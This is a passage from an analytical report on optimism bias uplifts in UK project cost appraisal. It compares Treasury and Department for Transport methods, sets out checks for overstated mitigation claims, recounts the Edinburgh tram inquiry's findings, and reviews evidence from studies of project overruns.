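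His exception is for a single project whose risk analysis and mitigation go beyond what the average project in the class received. He wrote that there is an argument for placing such a project in the middle of the distribution. Teams usually think their budget is the best estimate of the final cost, but in most past projects the budget was too low. Placing a project in the middle means accepting that its team is right this time. A £100 million road would then need no uplift, instead of a 15% uplift, for an even chance of staying within budget. The size of this concession helps explain why he demands a higher unit cost as proof.

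After the decision to build, Flyvbjerg allowed the uplift to fall automatically by the share of the budget already spent. Suppose a £100 million railway starts with an uplift of 40%. After £25 million of spending, the uplift falls by a quarter to 30%, and the forecast is £130 million. This is the same as keeping the full 40% on the £75 million still to spend.

The rule is attractive because it needs only the accounts, not a judgement about mitigation. But spending is a poor measure of progress on a project that is already overrunning. If the £25 million had paid for work budgeted at £20 million, there would be £80 million of work left. With the 40% uplift on that work, plus the £25 million already spent, the forecast should be £137 million. Once the railway had spent its whole £100 million, the uplift would be zero, even if half the track had not been laid. The rule is safe only if somebody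 first checks how much of the work is done.

The present stage table mostly meets Flyvbjerg's standard, since its reductions come from data on past projects and a promoter cannot argue for them. The permission to go below the table's uplifts is looser. It requires independent verification and good governance, which are sensible conditions but are not evidence that projects that meet them cost less than others.

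### One station under both methods

Suppose a promoter is preparing the full business case for a new station with a base cost of £100 million. The Department for Transport's table gives an uplift of 44%, so the estimate is £144 million. Under HM Treasury's older method, the uplift for a non-standard building should ideally fall to 4% by contract award, so the estimate could be £104 million. (An ordinary station might count as a standard building, with a lower bound of 2%.) The £40 million difference could easily affect whether the station looks worth building.

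The 4% is a target for a promoter that has dealt with nearly every cause of overruns, and the 44% is an average for promoters of all kinds, so the gap between them doesn't show that one method is ten times as cautious as the other. The Treasury method also produces many other results, depending on the scores.

| Basis for the £100 million station | Uplift | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury upper bound, with no mitigation | 51% | £151m |
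| Transport table at full business case | 44% | £144m |
| Treasury method with the example hospital's scores | 39% | £139m |
| Treasury method with everything fully mitigated except external influences | 13.8% | £113.8m |
| Treasury lower bound | 4% | £104m |

The estimates exclude what the promoter spends on mitigation. If a promoter's scores removed about 14% of the Treasury uplift, the remaining uplift would be 44%, the same as in the transport table. The methods can therefore give similar results when the scores are modest, and nearly all of the £40 million depends on whether the approving body believes much higher scores.

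The timing also differs slightly, because the Treasury gives no figure for the full business case. But that case normally comes just before the contract, so there is little time for the uplift to fall from 44% to 4%.

The difference in reference classes is more serious. Mott MacDonald's small sample of non-standard buildings was not specific to stations. In 2004 Flyvbjerg had no distribution for stations either, and used Mott MacDonald's range of 4% to 51%. The department's newer category has its own data, but it groups stations and depots with concert halls, offices and museums. A plain suburban station with two platforms is probably less likely to overrun than a concert hall, so 44% may be too high for it, and may be too low for a station built over a working underground line.

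Real station projects also usually include more than buildings. The department wants promoters to split these mixed projects and uplift each part separately. If £30 million of the £100 million is for track, the estimate is £70 million plus 44% for the buildings and £30 million plus 30% for the track, or £139.8 million in total.

The £100 million may already include an allowance for risk. If £15 million of that were contingency, the base cost would be £85 million and the uplifted total £122.4 million. The Department for Transport made a related point about an earlier study of rail projects, which compared final costs with estimates that left out contingency. An optimism bias of 20% in that study did not mean the railway had underestimated its costs by 20%, because it had set aside some money for overruns.

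The department's 44% uplift covers overruns in real terms, so inflation can still raise the total. If the promoter has used its own forecast of construction prices, the department adds a further 4.3% to the uplifted cost, because such forecasts have also been too low. This raises the station's cost from £144 million to about £150 million.

When the base cost, scope and treatment of inflation are the same, the two figures differ only in their starting point. The transport table starts from what usually happened to projects at this stage, and the promoter has to show why its station will do better. The Treasury's lower bound is what could happen if mitigation works almost perfectly. For an approving body that needs a forecast, 44% is the more sensible starting point. The body should move towards 4% only as far as the promoter can show that its project was better prepared than those behind the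 44%.

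## Checking a claimed reduction for overstatement

An approving body usually receives a claimed reduction as a table of scores with a lower uplift at the bottom. The multiplication is easy to check, but the reviewer's main task is to find out whether the promoter has done what each score implies. The official rules offer less help with this than they could.

### What the rules ask for

Under HM Treasury's 2003 guidance, a promoter must have "clear and tangible evidence" that it has mitigated a contributory factor before it reduces the uplift. The Treasury recommends independent verification, using the word "should", but does not require it. The only procedure it names for this is the Gateway Review, in which people from outside a project examine it at key decision points. The Treasury does not define tangible evidence or specify how independent the verifier has to be.

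The guidance requires evidence of mitigation before the uplift is reduced, but its own hospital example gives full credit for work still to be done. Mott MacDonald asked appraisers to look for evidence that the promoter has identified its risks and that they "will be managed", and a good plan would satisfy that. A promoter can therefore find official support for claiming a reduction before doing the work. The reviewer should still require the evidence first, because the hospital example is only an illustration of the rule.

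HM Treasury does not repeat the requirement for verified evidence in the 2026 Green Book's section on optimism bias. In its Spruce calculation, it assumes that the £30 million risk has gone. Promoters who use the percentages in the older guidance presumably still have to follow its verification rule, but a department that uses its own record of past errors could argue that the rule doesn't apply. This gap is odd because a claim to have prevented a £30 million risk needs checking at least as much as a score of 1.0 does.

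### Plans and proof

Three of the factors in the hospital example show how far a plan to reduce a risk can be from proof that the risk has been reduced. The Treasury has no list of the evidence required, so the right-hand column gives what a sensible reviewer might ask for.

| Factor | A plan to mitigate | Proof of mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Business case | Time set aside to define the scope | A specification that every user group has signed, and an estimate repriced to match it |
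| Site information | A survey that the promoter has commissioned | Survey results for the places where it will build, and a design and price that take account of them |
| Contractor capability | A rule that only experienced firms may bid | A signed contract with a named team, and that team's record on similar jobs |

The Treasury describes an inadequate business case as one that leaves out services or facilities, specifies outputs vaguely, or ignores some of the people who will use the building. A complete and well-presented document can have all of these faults, so a log of changes to the specification is more informative. If hospital departments are still adding rooms every month, the trust has not settled its scope and a high score is premature. The trust has a much better claim to a high score once the changes have stopped and the departments have signed off.

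A good site survey often finds problems. Commissioning the survey, or even having its results, mitigates nothing until the design or the price reflects the findings, so the reviewer should ask what changed in the estimate afterwards. An unchanged estimate may be reasonable for a farmer's field, but for an old gasworks, where contamination is likely, the reviewer should check where the surveyors drilled.

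Contractor capability is the hardest of the three to prove early. A promoter at outline business case has no contractor yet, so it can only describe the kind of firm it wants. The Treasury's description of this factor also covers firms with too few resources, poor safety standards and poor workmanship. A rule about experience does not directly address these problems, and nobody can observe safety or workmanship on this project until building starts. A strict shortlist seems to deserve some credit, but the hospital trust's full 1.0 is hard to justify.

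Reviewers have limited time, so they should start with the scores that are worth the most money. On a £100 million non-standard civil engineering project, the business case accounts for 35% of a £66 million uplift, or about £23 million, while site characteristics account for £3.3 million.

If a promoter claims to have *priced* a risk, its estimate should pass the unit-cost test that Flyvbjerg proposed with COWI. Suppose promoters of past tramways estimated £20 million per kilometre at approval but paid £28 million. A new promoter that has properly priced the usual risks should have an estimate close to £28 million. If its estimate is £20 million, it has probably made the same omissions as the others and has no case for a lower uplift. A low estimate is therefore strong evidence against the promoter's claim. A high estimate is only weak evidence for it, because inflation or expensive stations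 could also raise the unit cost, so the comparison has to use the same price year and a similar specification.

A promoter that says it has *prevented* a risk can pass review with an ordinary unit cost. But its project must then differ physically or contractually from the ones that overran, such as in its route, design or contractor's terms, and the reviewer can ask to see that difference.

### What a lower uplift is worth to the promoter

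Suppose a non-standard civil engineering project has a base cost of £100 million and benefits worth £260 million. Suppose also that funders tend to favour projects with a benefit-cost ratio (benefits divided by costs) of at least 2, and that the available evidence supports scores that remove 40% of the uplift, including a score of 0.4 for the business case.

| Basis for the uplift | Uplift | Cost | Benefit-cost ratio |
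|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 66% | £166.0m | 1.57 |
| Scores that the evidence supports | 39.6% | £139.6m | 1.86 |
| The same, but with the business case scored 0.82 | 29.9% | £129.9m | 2.00 |

Changing one judgement from 0.4 to 0.82 takes the project over the threshold. The promoter loses nothing by making the change, and the Treasury has not defined any point on the scale between 0 and 1 that would make 0.82 plainly wrong.

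HM Treasury now tells practitioners not to reject a proposal simply because its benefit-cost ratio is below some figure such as two. This weakens but does not remove the incentive to overstate a reduction. Practitioners still use these ratios for an initial ranking of options, and the Treasury wants proposals with relatively low ratios to be examined rigorously, so a promoter whose proposal has a higher ratio can expect less scrutiny.

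The best defence is to work out in advance which uplift would change the decision, a figure HM Treasury calls a switching value. In the Treasury's hypothetical Option Willow, the £2 million initial investment could rise by 29%, to £2.582 million, before the option's costs equalled its benefits. If the £2 million contains no uplift, Willow's benefits would still exceed its costs with the 24% uplift for a standard building, but not with the 51% for a non-standard one or the 39% that the example hospital had left after scoring. A reviewer who knows this will look closely at the choice of project type and at any scores that bring the uplift to, say, 28%, just under the switching value.

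Promoters' incentives also depend on who pays. When Flyvbjerg and COWI interviewed people who planned British transport projects, they found that local authorities generally did not finance their own major schemes, so one area would get the benefits while taxpayers everywhere shared any overrun. The interviewees knew of no major scheme that ministers had cancelled over rising costs once it had passed the business case stage, and they said the authorities aimed to "pass the test". Consultants had a milder version of the same interest, because a firm that helped a scheme through its business case would usually work on the later stages too. A consultant who expects that later work is therefore hardly independent enough to verify the promoter's claims, even though it is outside the promoter's organisation.

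These interviews are more than twenty years old, and Flyvbjerg presented the findings cautiously. The government had already begun to require a 25% local contribution to light rail schemes, which would give a council more reason to care about the final cost.

### Dishonesty and honest overconfidence

A promoter that gives too high a score may know it is too high or may sincerely believe it. One planner told Flyvbjerg and COWI that planners often know the real costs but find it difficult to tell councillors and private partners. But most of their interviewees attributed the neglect of risk more to routine than to an intent to cheat, in a field where nobody had asked for careful risk analysis.

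Sincere belief in an overstated reduction is arguably harder to deal with. In evidence to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry (2019), Flyvbjerg argued that the major problem with quantified risk assessment is its reliance on the subjective judgement of experts, who are as prone to optimism as everyone else. He accepted that a panel of experts will think of more risks than one person would. But if they are all optimistic, their average estimate will be too. Mitigation factors are also subjective judgements, often made by people assessing their own work.

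Deliberate misreporting and overconfidence call for different checks. To detect misreporting, the reviewer needs the original files and the correspondence about them, to compare what the promoter knew with what it reported. These records will not expose an overconfident team, because it will be as optimistic in private emails as in its business case. Only results from other projects, or from the team's earlier ones, can test whether its confidence is justified. The reviewer can refuse an unsupported score without first deciding whether the promoter was dishonest or overconfident.

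### The Edinburgh tram

The promoter of the Edinburgh tram, tie Limited, reduced its uplift to zero. A public inquiry later obtained emails and spreadsheets that show in detail how this happened. The company ran the project for the City of Edinburgh Council, and the council and Transport Scotland had £545 million available to fund it.

The first problem was the choice of project type. According to *Risk and Optimism Bias*, a chapter of the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's final report, tie's 2005 draft business case treated the tram as standard civil engineering, with a starting uplift of 44%. Flyvbjerg told the Inquiry that all the projects in that category were roads and that the tram belonged in the non-standard category, with an uplift of 66%. The 2004 transport guidance, which tie did not use, would have given an uplift of 57% for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The available funding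 could cover the 44% uplift but not the 57% or 66%. tie's risk manager said that the non-standard allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system".

The uplift then fell in stages. At one point tie's technical consultants had advised 14%, on top of a 10% contingency. In an undated internal paper, *Risk and Uncertainty*, tie's staff reported 5.6% after applying mitigation factors to the 44%. The final business case of December 2007 contained no uplift, only an allowance for the priced risks, although the Treasury's lower bound for standard civil engineering was 3%. In the 2005 draft, tie had already assumed that the uplift would be zero by contract award, so it had settled on the result before it did most of the mitigation.

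The scores came from the individual judgement of the risk owners, whom tie had made responsible for managing each risk. tie then averaged the scores across each risk area. Checking within the project was also muddled. tie had hired a team of advisers to review its designers' risk work. When it became unhappy with the designers, it gave that work to the advisers and had its own staff review it.

#### What tie claimed to have mitigated

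The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry found that tie's case rested largely on its procurement strategy. The designers would finish the design before the contractors priced it, another firm would move the pipes and cables under the streets before the tram works began, and the contractors would then accept most of the remaining risk. The measures were sensible and drew on a study of what had gone wrong on earlier tram projects, but tie did not carry them out. It kept the uplift at zero even though, by October 2007, its own draft business case recorded that the design would be incomplete when the contract was signed and that the utility works would continue until winter 2008.

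The contractors did not accept the risk either. The contract listed pricing assumptions, for example that the utility works would keep to their programme and that the contractors would find no obstructions below ground. If an assumption proved false, tie would have to pay more. Some were already false on the day of signing. In the final business case, tie had priced the risk from the utility works at about £11.5 million, but their cost overran by about £50 million.

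The base cost in tie's internal paper is £533.2 million, which probably covered more of the network than the part later built. A 44% uplift on that is £234.6 million and a 5.6% uplift is £29.9 million, so the scores had reduced the uplift by about £205 million. The risks in tie's register together had an average cost of £39 million. That leaves about £166 million in costs that tie must have either prevented or added to its base estimate. If it had added them, the unit-cost test should have shown a high cost per kilometre compared with other tramways. If it had prevented them, it should have had a finished design and relocated pipes to show the reviewer.

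tie also argued that it had been stricter than usual. It had set its risk allowance at the level it expected to be enough nine times in ten, known as P90, whereas most promoters use P80 and add an uplift. But *Risk and Uncertainty* contains the figures for both approaches. Base cost plus the P90 allowance comes to £592.2 million. Base cost plus the P80 allowance and the 5.6% uplift comes to £614.4 million. So the approach that tie described as more onerous was £22 million cheaper by its own calculation, even with an uplift that its staff had already cut by seven-eighths.

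#### Who checked it

Several outside bodies examined the project, and their conclusions depended on what they looked at. Arup and Transport Scotland looked at the figures. Arup, reviewing the business case in 2004, found the justification for reducing the uplift weak, and Transport Scotland thought a 12% allowance for risk was too low. Audit Scotland (2007) looked at management arrangements and found that they "appear sound", with procedures for managing risk and a procurement strategy aimed at minimising it. That autumn, a review team from the Office of Government Commerce, which ran the Gateway process, called tie's risk monitoring "impressive". The team also endorsed the size of the allowance, though the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry thought the team had confused the allowance with the spare funding.

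A promoter can manage a risk register well and still enter numbers that are far too low. This is a serious weakness in relying on Gateway Reviews to verify mitigation, at least where reviewers mainly examine procedures.

In the final business case, tie stated that it had decided, in consultation with Transport Scotland, not to apply an uplift. The Inquiry found no formal record of approval, accepted an official's evidence that Transport Scotland had not endorsed the decision, and concluded that the business case was misleading on this point. Writing to Transport Scotland in 2007 could have settled the matter.

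#### How the risk allowance shrank

With the uplift gone, the allowance for priced risks was the only protection left, and tie began to cut that too. In February 2008, after negotiated changes had raised the other costs by a net £18.65 million, tie cut the risk allowance from just under £49 million to £30.3 million, which left the total unchanged. Its risk manager, by then a different person, objected in writing that tie was reducing the allowance "while the risk has not actually been transferred or closed". He later said he had seen no evidence for the cuts.

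In May, after the contracts were signed, his superiors told him to take off another £1.3 million. The spreadsheet calculated its results from all the risks together, so he could not change one figure alone. He replaced formulas with typed numbers and told colleagues by email that he had "pockled" the file to get the result past the council. The word implies minor dishonesty. tie had also lowered the allowance by about £3 million by moving from P90 to P80, without explaining the change to the council.

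The Inquiry considered these sums immaterial beside the eventual overrun, but thought it important that tie's managers were willing to give the council untrue figures. It attributed the original decision to drop the uplift to a mixture of causes. The first risk manager seems to have sincerely believed that tie's heavy investment in understanding its risks had made an uplift unnecessary. But the Inquiry also had the impression that tie did not want an uplift because it would raise the estimated cost.

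#### The outturn

The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* puts the cost of the line at £835.7 million, 53% more than the £545 million budget. The budget had covered the whole route to Newhaven, but the line stopped at York Place. With the later extension, the total was due to exceed £1,043 million.

Even the full 66% uplift would not have predicted the outturn. The final business case had a total of £498 million, or about £449 million without the risk allowance. Adding 66% to the lower figure gives £745 million, which is still well below the outturn, although inflation accounts for some of the difference. The funding could cover an uplift of only about 21%, though, so applying almost any uplift from the official tables would have shown the council that it might run out of money. Yet tie had told the council that it was 95% certain to stay within the funding. When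 Oxford Global Projects later compiled a reference class of light rail schemes, it found that an even chance of avoiding an overrun required an uplift of 17%, and an 80% chance required 57%. On those figures, tie's chance of staying within the funding was probably not much better than even.

The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry put only part of the blame on tie. It accepted that a natural reading of the official guidance could lead promoters to make inappropriate reductions, and it recommended that governments revise the guidance and then review it at least every five years. Flyvbjerg told the Inquiry that a team with a documented record of beating the average might deserve a lower uplift, but that he had never come across a case where such an adjustment proved justified. He is well informed but partisan, having opposed subjective reductions since at least 2004. The tram project also can't show how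 often other promoters overstate their mitigation, because it was examined only after it had gone badly enough to need a public inquiry.

### The case against large uplifts

Refusing every reduction can also do harm. TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) reports that the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries asked the National Infrastructure Commission to study the effect of these "massive contingency allowances". The Institute thought they distorted comparisons between projects.

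Uplifts could lead a government to choose the worse project. Suppose a standard road and an unusual bridge each have a base cost of £100 million, with benefits of £200 million for the road and £210 million for the bridge. Before uplifts, the bridge looks slightly better, with a benefit-cost ratio of 2.1 against 2.0. After uplifts of 44% for the road and 66% for the bridge, the road looks better, with a ratio of 1.39 against 1.27. If both projects overrun by the average for their type, the uplifts have corrected a misleading comparison. But if the bridge's promoter has completed its surveys, settled the design and signed a contractor with a good record, the uplifts may have led the government to the worse project. The actuaries' worry is a good reason to give credit for strong evidence, but not for weak evidence, because leaving out a justified uplift also distorts the comparison.

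The other worry is that a project team will spend whatever it has. Flyvbjerg and COWI warned that available budgets "often tend to get used", and that outsiders cannot easily tell necessary spending from waste. An uplift could then seem accurate because the team had spent it. At the Inquiry, Flyvbjerg suggested making contingency money hard to draw down, and preferred contracts under which the contractor shares both savings and overruns. The internal paper by tie's staff described a version of the first idea, in which the project would manage within a lower reserve and the funder would hold the rest until the project applied for it.

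These measures let the approving body use a realistic figure in the appraisal without giving the project team the money. An unrealistically low budget also harms the building work. Flyvbjerg described teams that run out of money and then spend their time dealing with bad publicity and raising more funds.

### Signs of an overstated claim

Most of these signs have innocent explanations, so each is a reason to make the check beside it.

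| Sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The promoter has chosen the project type with the lower uplift | Recalculate with the other type, and look at which past projects each type contains |
| The evidence is in the future tense | Ask for the finished survey, signed specification or contract, and give no credit for work still to come |
| The person who manages a risk also scored it | Have someone with no stake in approval or later work rescore it without seeing the first score |
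| The final uplift is just below the switching value | Find the score that brought it there and examine that one first |
| The promoter says that it has priced its risks, but its unit costs are ordinary | Compare them with both the estimates and the outturns of similar projects |
| The design or enabling works are late, but the scores have not changed | Rescore every factor that depended on them |
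| The risk allowance falls by the same amount as the price rises | Find the contract clause that transferred the risk, and have a lawyer confirm what it does |
| The business case cites another body's agreement | Ask that body for its written approval |
| The confidence level or a formula has changed since the last version | Obtain the working spreadsheet, compare it with the earlier one and run it again |

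When a check fails, it is better to use the score that the evidence supports, and to tell the promoter what would raise it, than to split the difference. If reviewers settled on 0.6 when a promoter claimed 0.8 and the evidence supported 0.4, promoters would soon learn to claim 1.0. Approval can be conditional on further work, so a promoter that really is about to finish its survey loses little by waiting for the result.

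## Whether reduced uplifts match what projects cost

When a promoter cuts its uplift from 51% to 10%, it is in effect forecasting that projects prepared as well as its own overrun by about 10%. One project can't confirm or refute that forecast, because luck also affects how much a project overruns. Luck should roughly cancel out over many projects, so anyone with enough old business cases could check whether promoters had deserved their reductions.

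### How to test mitigation scores

The test would compare promoters' scores at approval with the overruns that followed. A researcher would take completed projects and copy the mitigation factors, remaining uplift and base cost from each business case as it stood at approval. They would then find each project's final cost, remove inflation, and calculate the overrun as a percentage of the base cost.

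Suppose the researcher finds 100 non-standard buildings that all started with the Treasury's 51% uplift. Fifty promoters had modest scores, which cut their uplift by a fifth, to about 41%. The other fifty had high scores, which cut theirs by four-fifths, to about 10%. The two groups' average overruns should be about 41% and 10% if the scores were deserved, and about equal if the scores were worthless. Averages of 45% and 35% would mean that the projects with high scores did overrun less, but that the gap was only about a third of what their promoters had claimed.

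The test needs a fair number of projects because overruns vary so much. If their standard deviation is 40 percentage points, the researcher needs about 27 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 31 points, and more than 250 in each for the same chance of detecting a gap of 10. With fifty in each group, the researcher would probably detect the gap if the scores were fully deserved, but could easily miss the smaller gap if they were only partly deserved.

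Even a large gap would not prove that mitigation caused it. Simple buildings get high scores more easily and probably overrun less anyway, so the researcher would have to compare similar buildings. A promoter with high scores may also get a smaller budget and remove a floor from the design to stay within it. Anyone who checked only the costs could mistake that for good risk management. It would help if outsiders rescored the old business cases without knowing how the projects turned out.

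None of the main British studies of overruns compares reduced uplifts with what projects went on to cost, and there may be no published study that does so. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) were still asking for a much simpler statistical check of the uplifts predicted since 2004 against what the projects then cost. The available studies compare estimates with outturns but don't record what promoters did about their risks, so they provide only indirect evidence about mitigation.

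### Typical overruns and extreme ones

The largest source on how overruns change from one business case to the next is Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The consultancy gathered cost data for the Department for Transport on about 7,000 completed projects, three-quarters of them IT systems. It compared final costs with base costs, leaving out inflation and contingency. The report gives overruns for 355 railways.

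| Estimate made at | Median overrun | Average overrun | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline case | 19% | 56% | 121% |
| Outline business case | 19% | 33% | 77% |
| Full business case | 19% | 30% | 60% |

Half of the railways overran by more than 19%, whichever estimate the overrun is measured from, a result Oxford Global Projects had not expected. The average overrun is smaller when measured from later estimates, but only because the worst overruns shrink. The department uses these averages in its stage table, so when it lets a railway's uplift fall from 56% to 30%, the reduction reflects a lower risk of very large overruns, while the typical railway's cost is still underestimated by as much as it was at the start.

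The peer reviewers thought the average was still the right figure for an uplift. A department that adds the average overrun to each of many projects should have about enough money in total, although some projects will overrun by more than the average. But the reviewers were uneasy that the consultancy had left the highest and lowest 5% of overruns out of its averages, since extreme results are part of the risk.

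Oxford Global Projects gives three possible explanations for the constant median. One is that much of the risk lies in construction, and so remains until building work is under way. Another is that planners anchor on their first figure and adjust it only slightly later, whatever they learn. The third is that major changes to what a project includes are a key cause of overruns, but a typical project doesn't have any, so they affect only the extremes.

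If the first explanation is right, ordinary preparation before approval does little about the risks that matter most to a typical project. If planners are anchoring, a promoter may have done useful surveys and still deserve no credit, because it never repriced the work. If the explanation about scope is right, the falling extremes may not be a sign of successful mitigation. Suppose a promoter estimates a railway at £100 million in its strategic outline case, then adds a tunnel and two stations and raises the estimate to £180 million in its outline business case. If the railway ends up costing £220 million, it has overrun the first estimate by 120% and the second by only 22%, even though the promoter updated its estimate without preventing any risks.

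#### One adjustment for every type of project

There is also good reason to doubt that the consultancy measured the effect of each stage separately for each type of project. The table gives the 80th percentile of cost overruns in the consultancy's international data, with one British group added at the end.

| Type of project | Strategic outline case | Outline business case | Full business case | First fall | Second fall |
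|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 121% | 77% | 60% | 44 points | 17 points |
| Roads | 108% | 64% | 47% | 44 | 17 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 123% | 79% | 62% | 44 | 17 |
| Buildings | 145% | 101% | 84% | 44 | 17 |
| Rolling stock | 125% | 81% | 64% | 44 | 17 |
| IT | 111% | 60% | 50% | 51 | 10 |
| Land and property | 116% | 62% | 11% | 54 | 51 |
| British bridges and tunnels (6 projects) | 168% | 124% | 107% | 44 | 17 |

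Separate measurements would be unlikely to give exactly the same two falls for five types of project, and a group of only six bridges and tunnels would be even less likely to match. The figures for delay also differ by 17 points between the outline and full business cases for railways, roads, buildings and rolling stock.

The most likely explanation is that Oxford Global Projects used pooled data to estimate one effect for each stage, then added it to the upper part of each project type's distribution at full business case. It doesn't explain how it built the distributions for the earlier stages, but the accompanying spreadsheet contains some signs of this procedure. The reviewers, De Reyck and colleagues, noticed that some road figures for the two earlier stages were identical to 13 decimal places, and that formulas calculated two of the outline-stage figures from those for the full business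 case. They asked whether the formulas were intentional but drew no conclusion from them. They judged the analysis rigorous on the whole, though they couldn't replicate it because the data were confidential.

If the consultancy did work this way, it found the constant median once, in the pooled data, and applied it to each type of project. The finding may still be right on average. But the figures can't show whether a ground survey does more for a tunnel than for an office, which an approving body would need to know before giving credit for a survey.

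The projects are also rather old for this purpose. The rail cost data end in 2011, and 128 of the 202 British roads were in the 2004 data, so promoters planned them before the Treasury had a scoring method. The figures mostly show the results of ordinary preparation by promoters who were not claiming a lower uplift for it.

### The evidence from small railway projects

*Optimism Bias Study* (2015), by De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, is more favourable to promoters who analyse their risks. It compared the final costs of 2,050 projects at Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, with earlier forecasts that already included an allowance for risk. The final costs were only 7% higher on average.

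Network Rail's guidelines added 60% to the base cost at the first stage, when it decides what it wants, and 40% at the second, when it decides whether that is feasible. From the third stage, when it chooses an option, it used the average result of a quantified risk assessment instead. Final costs exceeded the risk-assessed forecasts made at that stage by 18%, those made when it developed the option by 9%, and those made at detailed design by 4%. De Reyck and colleagues argued that a proper risk assessment removes the need for an uplift, and wanted such assessments to replace uplifts at the later stages. But they recommended keeping small uplifts until Network Rail's assessments improved, because its ranges of possible costs were probably too narrow. The Department for Transport still asks for both a risk assessment and an uplift.

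The study supports the idea that pricing risks makes an estimate more accurate, but it does not show that anyone reduced those risks. For a job with a base cost of £1 million, the recommended uplift in the first two stages is 64%, which gives an expected cost of £1.64 million. If the risk assessment later adds £390,000, the 18% uplift applies to £1.39 million, and the expected cost is still £1.64 million even though the uplift has fallen by 46 percentage points.

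#### How far the results carry over to large projects

Half of the projects cost less than £509,000, which is less than the Treasury's example hospital planned to spend on improving its business case. Many involved work such as making stations accessible. Oxford Global Projects examined 5,294 Network Rail projects, with a median size of £650,000, and reached the same results. However, it suggested that only rail projects below £7 million should count as maintenance and enhancement work, the category to which these results apply.

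Projects above £50 million in the 2015 study finished 9% below forecast on average. This is some evidence against the assumption that large projects always do worse, but the study included fewer than 30 such projects. Complexity seems to have mattered more than size. Projects that Network Rail carried out with a consortium overran their forecasts by 12% on average, while its simpler projects came out exactly on target. Among forecasts made when Network Rail chose an option, the overruns were 27% for consortium projects and 7% for simpler ones. Risk assessment was therefore least adequate on the more complex projects.

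The sample probably favoured quick projects too. The researchers collected their data between September 2013 and May 2014 and excluded projects from before 2009, so a project had to go from first estimate to final cost within about five years. The Department for Transport noted that the enhancement schemes planned for 2014 to 2019 were missing because they were unfinished. It said that appraisers of large or complicated schemes should contact it and use better evidence where they could.

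The first phase of HS2, the high-speed railway from London, applied the approach on a much larger scale, using detailed risk assessments informed by the results of past projects instead of percentage uplifts. The LSE critics point out that the estimate for HS2 as a whole had risen from £50 billion to £106 billion by 2020. One troubled megaproject isn't enough to show that risk assessment fails on large schemes, but it is a good reason not to assume that a method that works for station ramps will work for them.

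#### Forecasts that came true too neatly

More than a quarter of the Network Rail projects cost exactly the amount first forecast. De Reyck and colleagues suspected that teams had spent the money because it was available, or had cut the scope when it ran out. Either way, the match is not evidence of good risk management on those projects.

The records also lacked the allowances, so the researchers assumed that Network Rail had followed its guidelines on average. They removed projects whose costs had risen by more than 500% or fallen by more than half, partly because these might have changed scope. This may have been sensible for small jobs with unreliable records, but it discards some of the extreme cases, where Oxford Global Projects found all the change between stages. Of the 2,050 projects, 1,685 had an estimate from only one stage. The 18% and 4% figures therefore come mostly from different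 projects, and the fall between them may partly reflect which projects had records at which stage.

Three of the four peer reviewers of the 2020 report had worked on the 2015 study, and they used its data to question the constant median. They found medians of 40% and 60% in the first two stages, and about zero in the later ones, where the forecasts included priced risks. The first two figures match the 60% and 40% allowances that the study had assumed. If the median project spent exactly what its forecast allowed, the calculation would return those percentages whatever had happened to its risks, so they may not show that typical overruns change with the stage. The disagreement with Oxford Global Projects may come entirely from the assumed allowances.

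### What supports the Treasury's lower bounds

Mott MacDonald based its lower bounds on a fall in overruns, which it attributed to risk management, closer cost monitoring, more careful project definition and similar practices. That is plausible, but comparing projects that used these practices with projects that didn't would provide much stronger evidence. According to a footnote, the bounds are "indicative starting values" and the lower bound is not the lowest level a project can achieve.

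Flyvbjerg observed that the ranges came without a probability distribution, so nobody can work out how many well-managed projects should reach 3% or 4%. This makes the bounds hard to test even with good data.

Before the 2015 study, the transport department's rail uplifts fell from 66% to 50%, 40%, 18% and finally 6% as a project advanced. The first and last figures are the Treasury's bounds for non-standard civil engineering, and De Reyck and colleagues report that those in between were extrapolated. A promoter could therefore reduce its uplift from 50% to 40% between feasibility and the choice of an option, although neither figure was based on data from projects at those stages. Halcrow, a consultancy that studied 245 rail projects for the department in 2008, also had to extrapolate its uplifts for the middle stages.

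Later data allow a rough comparison with the lower bounds. The averages are from Oxford Global Projects, for estimates made at full business case.

| Type of project | Lower bound | Average overrun, all countries | Average overrun, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 3% | 22% | 20% (202 projects) |
| Rail | 3–6% | 30% | 39% (18) |
| Bridges and tunnels | 6% | 28% | 60% (6) |
| Buildings | 2–4% | 44% | 26% (25) |
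| IT | 10% | 42% | 9% (171) |

The lower bounds are targets, not averages, and some projects did finish that close to their estimates. About one in ten British roads was built for no more than its base cost. Nobody has checked whether those roads had the best risk mitigation.

The peer reviewers suggest a more innocent reason for much of the gap. Transport promoters used to apply the late-stage uplifts to estimates that already included priced risks, whereas Oxford Global Projects started from the base cost. If a road has a base cost of £100 million and a risk assessment adds £18 million, a 3% uplift gives a total of about £121.5 million, close to the £120 million implied by the average British overrun. The 4% that remained at detailed design in the Network Rail study is also near the lower bounds for civil engineering.

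So 3% may be a reasonable addition to a good risk assessment. But the Treasury's method applies it to the base cost, which gives £103 million for the same road. A promoter that relied on this lower bound would leave out most of the typical overrun on British roads, even if its mitigation was somewhat better than average.

British IT is the one close match in the table, but it does not support the Treasury's range. The average overrun for those projects was only 35% even at the strategic outline case, far below the 200% upper bound. De Reyck and colleagues suspected that the 200% was out of date "or perhaps never was" accurate. If an IT promoter's uplift falls from 200% to 10%, most of that reduction may therefore be credit for removing an overrun that was never likely to happen.

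### British projects since the uplifts began

If uplifts and the mitigation they encourage have worked, British forecasts should have improved. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) found that they had, by comparing Britain, which uses reference class forecasting, with the United States as a country without it. British projects beat their targeted probability of finishing within budget by 12%, while American projects fell short of theirs by 17%.

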